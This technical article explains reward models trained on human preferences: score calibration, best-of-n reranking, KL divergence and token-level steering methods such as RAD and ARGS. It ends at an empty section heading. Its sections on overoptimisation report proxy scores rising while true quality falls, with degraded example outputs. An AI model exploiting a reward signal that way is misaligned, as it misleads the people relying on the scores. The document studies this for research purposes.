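# Using preference-trained reward models to guide text generation, and calibrating their scores

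## What a preference-trained reward model is and what its score means

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another program has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Reward models were originally built for reinforcement learning, which changes a language model's weights so that its answers score higher. The scores are also useful when the weights stay fixed, and many reward models are now free to download. Training determines less about a score than readers might expect from a single number, and this limits how the score can be used.

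### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until the pick is a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians:

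$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The decoding program can pick in more than one way. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time and so gives the same answer on every run. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and two runs on one prompt usually part ways within a few words. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. The network's last layer gives each token $v$ a raw score $s(v)$, and

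$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(s(v)/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(s(u)/\tau)}$$

If three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 67, 24 and 9 percent. The top token's probability rises to 87 percent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51 percent at temperature 2. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature nears zero, and a uniform random choice as the temperature becomes very high. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) describes both limits.

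A language model can give many different answers to one prompt, some better than others. The probabilities it assigns to those answers are a poor guide to which are better. Training on human text teaches a model to match that text, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. A reward model is trained on human preferences in an attempt to capture that distinction.

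### From comparisons to a number

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI hired workers through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms to read Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and choose the better summary. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. On a subset, the workers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. Even careful judges disagree on about one pair in four, so no score can predict individual labels of this kind much better than the judges predict each other.

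Raters are asked to compare answers rather than grade them because a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two is safer or more accurate, as Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence*. One ranking also produces many comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, people ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. These pairs overlap heavily, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), shuffling them into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit, so the team kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step.

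A preference label records which answer was preferred, but not why. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, but the data do not record whether the name, the extra length or the caution decided it. A reward model has to estimate that from thousands of other pairs. Some preference labels come from ground-truth checks or other language models rather than people, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues note in *REWARDBENCH 2* (2025).

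To build the reward model, engineers usually start from a trained language model. Its last layer turns an internal vector (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) into a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. They replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. They use the vector at the answer's last token because it is the only one computed from the whole text. Then they train the entire network on the preference pairs.

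The training needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of an answer is $e^r$, where $r$ is its score, the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

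Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choices people actually made. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 12 and 10. The gap is 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a judge would choose the first answer 88 times in 100. If the judge chose the first answer, the loss is 0.13. If the judge chose the second, the loss is 2.13, and the next training step pushes the first score down and the second up. Adding 100 to both scores gives 112 and 110, but the gap is still 2, so the probability and the loss for either choice stay the same.

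### An offset for every prompt

The two answers in a training pair share a prompt. The constant in the example therefore need not be the same everywhere: it can be 100 for one prompt, −7 for the next and anything at all for a third. Write $c(x)$ for any function of the prompt alone and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

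and the two reward models make identical predictions for every pair of answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two such reward functions equivalent, and treat the ambiguity as a long-known weakness of this family of models. Here is what it allows, with invented scores:

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first answer | 12 | 12 |
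| Prompt 1, second answer | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt 2, first answer | 7 | 27 |
| Prompt 2, second answer | 4 | 24 |

Both models have the same loss on any data that compare answers to the same prompt. Model A scores the answers to prompt 1 higher, while model B scores the answers to prompt 2 higher, and no amount of such data could settle which is right. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would determine the offsets, but the usual datasets contain none.

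A common partial fix is to shift all the scores by a constant after training. Stiennon and colleagues did this so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Zero then represents the average score of the reference summaries across the dataset, but the shift doesn't change the differences between prompts because it is the same for all of them.

It also follows that a score of 12 is not a probability. Only the difference between two scores translates into log odds. Descriptions of reward models are often imprecise about this. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, write that the model predicts the log odds that a summary is the better one, which can only be true relative to another summary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for any application that needs a probability, such as deciding which of several models should handle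 a request.

In practice, though, the offsets are far from random. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled the answers to 378 prompts, four per prompt, and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other, separately generated answers to the same prompt. The subtraction cannot change the order of answers within a prompt, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected answers for all six reward models in the main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points. So the part of the score that the loss leaves free contained some information about quality. A plausible reason is that the same weights score every prompt, so features that mark a poor answer to one prompt tend to lower scores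 on other prompts too. The training objective doesn't guarantee this, and anyone who later puts scores on a common scale has to decide how much of this information to keep.

### What the single number leaves out

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one number per answer is enough. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of this assumption. If people prefer answer A to B with log odds of 2, and B to C with log odds of 1, then the scores of A and C must differ by 3, and people should choose A over C about 95 percent of the time. If they choose A only 60 percent of the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, and training produces a compromise between them. In general, an exact score exists only when the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C, and C back to A.

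Passing the test does not show that the score measures the substance of an answer. A steady preference for familiar formats or concise answers also fits into a single score, and it can outweigh substance. A reward model may therefore predict its judges very well and still have learned their habits. Zhao similarly describes the formula as a convenient likelihood for noisy labels, not a claim that human values are literally one number. Those labels also reflect fatigue, instructions and disagreement about values.

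### Other models that grade answers

Three other kinds of model do similar work and are often called reward models too. A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often a critique followed by a preference label, as in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). A verifier, or outcome reward model, learns from answers marked right or wrong and outputs a probability that an answer is correct. A process reward model grades each step of a chain of reasoning.

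The training data and loss distinguish these types better than the subject matter does. A model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution is still a Bradley-Terry model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states, so its scores have the same free offset. A verifier's scores have no free offset because its training labels each apply to a single answer.

### Why use a reward model while generating

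Reinforcement learning builds the reward model's preferences into the language model's weights. This requires access to the weights and a lot of computation, and the training can be unstable. Khanov and colleagues point out that developers must also repeat it whenever they change the reward model. Using the reward model during generation avoids these problems because the generator, the language model that writes the answers, stays frozen. Nobody needs access to its training, and a user who wants a different standard of quality can quickly swap one reward model for another. The reward model can also be much smaller than the generator. *LLMdoctor* (2026) describes a line of work in which a small reward model guides a large frozen generator. However, this approach adds computation to every answer, whereas reinforcement learning is done once for each reward model.

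The simplest use of a reward model is to rank finished answers. The generator samples several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. This only requires comparing answers to the same prompt, which is what the reward model was trained to do, and any offset shared by all scores for that prompt cancels. The method also works with a generator available only through a commercial API, because the reward model needs only the text.

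Reward models can also steer an unfinished answer. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), token-level methods do this by adding a weighted reward to the log probability of each possible next token. The offset cancels here as well, but standard training uses only the score at the last token, so it doesn't constrain the scores at earlier tokens. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models in the standard way from seven different language models. They picked the better of two complete answers 84 to 94 percent of the time, but only 48 to 60 percent of the time when given just the first half of each answer. Guessing would give 50 percent.

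The third use is to evaluate language models by averaging the scores of their answers over a set of prompts. If two models answer the same prompts, the offsets cancel in the difference between their averages, but not in the percentage change. For example, a rise in the average from 5 to 6 is a 20 percent increase, but adding 100 to every score, which leaves the training loss unchanged, reduces the same improvement to about 1 percent. Khanov and colleagues report that their steering method raised the average reward by 19.56 percent over greedy decoding. The direction of that change is informative, but the percentage depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

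## Reranking and best-of-n, 2019 to 2024

Reranking is older than reward models. In the early 2000s, many machine translation systems produced a list of candidate translations for each sentence, and a second model reordered the list using information that was too slow or awkward to use during the search. This model usually learned from reference translations, which preference learning later replaced with people's choices. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models on human comparisons of generated text and used them for reinforcement learning. In 2020, alongside reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues tried a simpler method they called best-of-N, in which they sampled many summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest score. Researchers still use it as a baseline for later methods.

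### The procedure

1. Choose a number n and a sampling temperature above zero.
2. Sample n complete answers to the prompt from the generator, independently of one another.
3. Score each answer, together with the prompt, with the reward model.
4. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

Stiennon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, since greedy decoding would produce the same answer every time. Best-of-n requires generating and scoring n answers, whereas ordinary sampling generates one, although the n samples can be generated in parallel. Only the order of the scores matters, so shifting them or rescaling them by a positive factor does not change which answer is selected.

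### Early tests with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues mostly used values of n from 8 to 512. They sent some of the selected summaries back to their labellers for comparison and trained the next reward model on the results. In a separate test, they raised n to 2,048 and asked people to compare the selected summaries with human-written ones. They ran this test with several reward models and with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference. The summaries selected by ROUGE were best at a smaller n, and even then people preferred them much less often than the best ones selected by the reward models.

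The paper's headline result is for reinforcement learning. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. Labellers judged best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be about equally good when both reached the same average reward model score, so best-of-n can deliver the same kind of improvement if n is large enough to reach that score.

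Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, put best-of-n at the centre of a system. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to research a question in a text-only web browser and write an answer with references. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The generator learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations, and the reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons. For each question the system made 4, 16 or 64 full attempts, each with its own browsing, and returned the one with the highest score. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters and n = 64:

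| Best-of-64 answers compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Answers by the people who gave the demonstrations | 56% |
| The highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| Answers from the same model without selection | 68% |

Ties count as half a win. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed all references from the model's answers and hired new judges with minimal instructions, so that they would behave more like ordinary readers. The last row isolates the effect of selection. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model did less well than best-of-n, winning 58 percent of comparisons with the generator that had not been trained for reward, and combining the two methods helped little more than best-of-n alone.

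The comparison is unequal because best-of-64 does 64 times as much browsing and writing for every question. Nakano and colleagues also suggest that browsing favours selection, because the system can visit many more websites and judge what it found afterwards. The reward model's training data also included many answers chosen by best-of-n, which may have made best-of-n less likely to exploit the model's errors.

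People's judgements are expensive, so the same team worked out how to predict the result for many values of n from one batch of samples. They draw N answers, with N at least as large as the biggest n of interest, and sort them by score. The answer in position i, counting from the lowest score, is the best of a randomly chosen group of n with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

With N = 4 and n = 2, for instance, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. A second reward model, trained on different comparisons, then scores the answers, because the first model's scores are too high for answers it was used to choose. The average of the second model's scores, weighted by these probabilities, estimates the quality of best-of-n. The estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but Nakano and colleagues expected them to be too high at larger n, where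 selection would start to favor answers that both reward models mistakenly scored highly.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used the same procedure to select for correctness instead of preference. They trained a verifier on 100 sampled solutions to each of 7,500 school mathematics problems, counting a solution as correct if its final answer was right. On new problems, the system again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from a generator 30 times larger. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so they suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues. They mention a similar earlier system, by Nichols and colleagues (2020), that ranked sampled story continuations with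 a model trained on human preferences.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) tested a 6-billion-parameter system that sampled many solutions to each problem and used a verifier to choose among them. Its performance improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. The paper proposes that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

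### How often the selected answer wins

Suppose the reward model itself is the judge. How often does the best of n answers beat one more answer from the same generator? Draw n + 1 answers, give the first n to best-of-n and keep the last as the opponent. All of them come from the same distribution, so if no two scores are equal, each has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of being the highest. Best-of-n loses only when the opponent is the highest. Its win rate is therefore

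$$1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

For n = 64, the formula gives 98.5 percent, far above the 68 percent of the time that human judges preferred WebGPT's answers in nearly the same comparison. The figures differ partly because the formula counts a win by any margin, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model a lead of 0.1 points means that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52 percent of the time. The reward model also makes mistakes, which cannot be detected from its own scores.

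The derivation assumes only that the reward model gives different answers different scores. A function that assigned a fixed random number to every possible answer would also win n/(n + 1) of the time when its own scores decide the winner. A high win rate is therefore no evidence of better answers when it is measured by the same reward model that selected them.

### How far selection moves the answers

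The returned answers follow a different distribution from the generator's. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over returned answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is with reranking than without it. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. If every returned answer became ten times more likely, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the distribution did not change, it would be zero.

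Researchers track this number for two reasons. The first, given in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), is that a generator that moves only a little keeps most of its other abilities. The second is that the reward model learned from a limited range of text and becomes less reliable as answers move away from that range.

For best-of-n there is a well-known formula. Give each answer a CDF value u, the share of the generator's answers to the same prompt that score below it. (CDF stands for cumulative distribution function.) If no single answer is at all likely, the CDF value of a random sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n samples lies below u only if all n do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives a density of $nu^{n-1}$, and this is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability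 of an answer at u. With n = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely and an answer of median quality becomes half as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The three values of n from WebGPT give:

| n | Win rate by the reward model's own scores | KL divergence from the formula |
|---|---|---|
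| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 nats |

Going from 16 to 64 answers raises the win rate by 4.4 percentage points but takes four times as much computation. The divergence from the starting model also grows slowly, with the logarithm of n. The final reinforcement-trained models of Stiennon and colleagues were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. According to the formula, best-of-n would need more than three million samples per prompt to reach 14 nats.

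Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. They also proved that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate when ties count as half. The derivation above assumed that no single answer is likely, but real generators produce the same answer more than once, especially when good answers are short, and choosing among identical samples changes nothing.

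Their simplest example is a generator with two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, of which one scores 1 and the other 0. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n samples are bad, which has probability $1/2^n$. Writing q for this probability, the KL divergence is

$$\log 2 + q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

At n = 4, q is 1/16 and the divergence is 0.46 nats, whereas the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, q approaches zero and the divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, because the good answer started with probability 1/2 and can at most become twice as likely. The formula's value grows without limit. The win rate against a single sample from the generator also levels off. Once best-of-n always returns the good answer, the single sample is bad and loses half the time, and is equally good and ties the other half. Counting ties as half a win gives a win rate of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75,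 which drawing more samples can't raise.

The correction hardly matters for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the generator's most likely answer. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. The correction does matter for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where they found a large error with only about 20 samples from Google's Gemma 9B. They offer a better estimate that uses the generator's probability for the answer that best-of-n returned.

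The correction favors best-of-n, because papers that plotted reward or win rate against the formula overstated how far the method moved from the generator. In the numerical examples of Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n came close to the highest win rate possible at the same divergence. That win rate is based on the reward model's scores, so the result shows how efficiently best-of-n raises the score but not whether the answers improve.

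### Measuring overoptimisation

By 2022 there were several signs that raising a reward model's score too far could make the text worse. Stiennon and colleagues had trained generators to optimise an early reward model's score with increasing strength. People liked the summaries better at first and then much less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, includes an example based on a post by a 28-year-old who wonders whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The overoptimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". But nobody had measured the effect carefully, because each point on a curve would have required many human judgements.

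Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judges by using a reward model instead. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, called it the gold model, and defined its scores as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Best-of-n then selected answers by a proxy's score, and the gold model scored the selected answers. Because the gold model could score any number of answers cheaply, they could measure quality, as they had defined it, at very large n.

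The proxy's score kept rising with n. The gold score rose, flattened and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the average gold score of the generator's own answers to zero, they found that the gold score R followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality improves at the start and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The gold score peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and all the improvement is gone at d = α/β. For example, with the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples. It returns to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

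Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data. But they had no theoretical derivation for the form, and they couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score. Because d is calculated from n for best-of-n, the later correction to the KL formula changes only the labels on the horizontal axis, not the measured gold scores.

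With the generator and data held fixed, larger proxies reached a higher maximum gold score. β fell smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the proxy's parameter count grew. These trends make the peak predictable for a proxy of a new size.

More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Their average loss at 2,000 was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50 percent. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and improved the gold score substantially. Gao and colleagues couldn't describe how α and β depend on data as simply as they could for model size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) lists an explicit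 law for data size as missing from their work.

The size of the generator mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers started out better, but both generators' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

They also ran the experiment with reinforcement learning, which used far more KL divergence than best-of-n before the gold score improved and before it began to fall. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead. KL divergence works well as a scale within each method, but a value of 5 nats therefore doesn't represent a comparable amount of optimisation in both.

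### Why the gold score falls

If a score is true quality plus independent random error, the highest-scoring of many answers probably had a lucky error as well as good quality, so it tends to be worse than its score suggests. Gao and colleagues analyze the case where quality and error are both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average. But under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality, so this kind of error can slow the improvement from sampling more answers but can't reverse it.

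The fall needs another explanation, and they attribute it mostly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it in answers that are already far too long. They therefore interpret β largely as a measure of how poorly the proxy scores unfamiliar answers, which would explain why β falls as proxies get larger. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't directly separate the causes.

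One of their examples shows what selection does on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers as n increased:

| n | Selected answer, in short | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
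| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The procedure found the right answer at n = 10 but then discarded it because other answers scored higher. The gold scores fluctuate, as they do on most single prompts, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

The last row also shows the main weakness of the design. The gold model, which stood in for human judges, got the riddle wrong by scoring the pothole above the sponge. It is an imperfect imitation of human preferences, built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, and it may share some of their errors. Where it does, its score would keep rising after people had stopped seeing any improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possible overlap, and also that their experiment leaves out the gap between the choices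 labellers make and what people want. The labels were also unrealistically clean, since the gold model, unlike human judges, is always consistent.

Their results are therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve and the value of larger reward models and more data, but weaker evidence about the n at which people would start to see worse answers. The mathematics results of Cobbe and colleagues are in one respect firmer evidence that a turning point exists, because known final answers decided which solutions were correct. But their peak at about 400 samples comes from one verifier and one set of problems, and WebGPT's much larger reward model was still helping at 64 samples.

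## Steering generation token by token, 2020 to 2024

Best-of-n finishes every answer before it discards any, so it uses as much computation on an answer with a hopeless first sentence as on a good one. Token-level steering tries to avoid this waste by having a second model adjust the next-token probabilities at each step while the generator writes a single answer. This requires scoring unfinished answers, or prefixes, which causes most of the problems with these methods.

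### Classifiers that reweight tokens

The first systems steered text towards an attribute, such as a positive tone, and did not use human preferences. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) ran a small language model twice at each step, once with a code for the wanted attribute and once with a code for its opposite. It used Bayes' rule to compare the two sets of probabilities and estimate how strongly each possible next token indicated the attribute, then shifted the generator's probabilities accordingly. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have the attribute, and multiplied the generator's probabilities by that prediction. It gave each training prefix the label of the whole text it came from. The classifier gave the system some ability to prepare for later words. For example, when a line of verse had to rhyme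 with "fear", the system wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" landed on the tenth syllable.

### Reward-Augmented Decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used a reward model in place of the classifier. Their method, RAD, appends each of the k most probable next tokens to the prefix and scores the k extended prefixes with the reward model. It then multiplies each score by β, which sets the strength of the steering, adds the result to the generator's raw score for that token, and samples the next token using the adjusted scores.

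Their reward model was GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters. It learned from human ratings of single texts, between 0 and 1, for toxicity or sentiment. These are not preference pairs, so its scores have no free offset. For a text of $l$ tokens with rating $\hat r$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t}$$

where $r_t$ is the model's output after $t$ tokens. Every prefix has to predict the final rating, and later prefixes count for more.

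Using GPT-2 as the reward model saves computation. In a left-to-right transformer, the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a program can store the earlier vectors and compute only the new one when a token is added. For a 100-token answer with k = 20, this reduces the number of tokens processed from 101,000, if every extended prefix were reread from the start, to 2,000. The stored vectors take up memory, which grows with k. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD multiplies the total computation for decoding by 3.4 when the generator is GPT-2 Large, but only by 1.03 when it is the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

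RAD was tested by sampling 25 short continuations of each prompt and recording the highest toxicity score that a separate classifier gave any of them. The average fell from 0.384 without steering to 0.148 at a steering strength of β = 100. Perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is according to a larger language model, rose only from 11.3 to 13.7. At β = 300, toxicity fell to 0.099 but perplexity reached 20.

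### ARGS and a worked step

ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, brought this procedure to reward models trained on preference pairs. Khanov and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained only on finished answers, and applied it to prefixes. For each of the k most probable tokens $v$ after prefix $s$, ARGS computes

$$\log p(v \mid x, s) + \beta\, r(x, sv)$$

where $sv$ is the prefix with $v$ added. The greedy version picks the token with the highest total. The sampling version turns the totals into probabilities and draws one.

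Suppose someone asks for help falling asleep and the answer so far is "Before bed, you could". With k = 3 and invented numbers, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Generator's probability | Log probability | Prefix score | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drink | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| read | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.0 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| stretch | 0.10 | −2.30 | 1.2 | −1.70 | −0.50 |

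At β = 0.5, greedy ARGS chooses "drink", the generator's most probable token. At β = 1.5, it chooses "read". "Stretch" has the best score but is too improbable to be chosen in either case. The sampling version, at temperature 1, would draw "drink", "read" and "stretch" with probabilities of 49, 37 and 14 percent at β = 0.5, and 29, 49 and 22 percent at β = 1.5. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a value that works well for one reward model may not suit another. Deng and Raffel, whose scores lie between 0 and 1, tried values of β from 10 to 500, while Khanov and colleagues used 1.5 for their main tests.

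Those tests used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA generator, k = 10 and answers of at most 128 tokens. GPT-4 judged answers to 300 prompts, and ARGS won or tied 64 percent of the time against greedy decoding but only 54 percent against ordinary sampling from the top k tokens. If more than about 9 percent of the comparisons with sampling were ties, ARGS lost more often than it won. Greedy decoding is also a weak baseline for a model of this kind because it tends to loop. In one of the paper's examples, it produced three nearly identical questions about how many strings of Christmas lights the user wants to connect. Some of the gain over greedy decoding may come from breaking such loops, which sampling also does.

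The average score from the reward model used for steering rose with β up to a point and then fell. This differs from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the proxy's score kept rising while quality dropped. Choosing the best-scoring token at each step evidently does not guarantee the best-scoring answer.

### The distribution these methods aim at

What should a steered generator produce, ideally? Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, take the answer from reinforcement learning. Call the generator's distribution $p$ and look for a distribution $q$ that has a high average score but stays close to $p$:

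$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{q}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Multiplying by β and writing out the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\beta r(x,y) - \log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right] = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$$

with

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best choice is therefore $q = p^*$, the generator's distribution reweighted towards high rewards. At β = 1, one extra point of reward makes an answer $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely relative to the others. The free offset from Bradley-Terry training does not change $p^*$, because adding a constant to all scores for a prompt multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor.

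This formula covers whole answers, and a generator needs probabilities for the next token. Under $p^*$, the probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that begin with it. Let

$$W(s) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, s)\, e^{\beta r(x,\, sz)}$$

where $z$ runs over every possible continuation of $s$ to the end of the answer. Dividing the probability of $sv$ by that of $s$ gives the exact rule:

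$$p^*(v \mid x, s) = p(v \mid x, s)\,\frac{W(sv)}{W(s)}$$

Because $W(s)$ is the same for all candidates, sampling with the ARGS formula would be exactly right if the prefix score were $\frac{1}{\beta}\log W(sv)$ and $k$ covered the whole vocabulary. Nobody can compute that score directly, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, the sum has about $10^{90}$ terms.

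Any practical prefix score is a substitute for this quantity, and the substitutes can disagree. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give an example with two prefixes. From the first, the generator goes on to an answer with reward 6 half the time and to one with reward −6 the other half. (Think of "drink", which could lead to herbal tea or to whisky.) From the second, it always reaches an answer with reward 4. The exact values for two choices of β are easy to add:

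| Prefix score | First prefix | Second prefix | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the continuations | 0 | 4 | Second |
| Reward of the best continuation | 6 | 4 | First |
| Exact value at β = 0.1 | 1.7 | 4 | Second |
| Exact value at β = 1 | 5.3 | 4 | First |

The exact score is close to the average reward over possible continuations when steering is weak, and close to the maximum when steering is strong. This is because strong steering also acts on later tokens, so it will reliably avoid the whisky. RAD is trained with squared error to predict the average over its training texts. Controlled Decoding, described in the next section, is trained to predict the average over the generator's own continuations.

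### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

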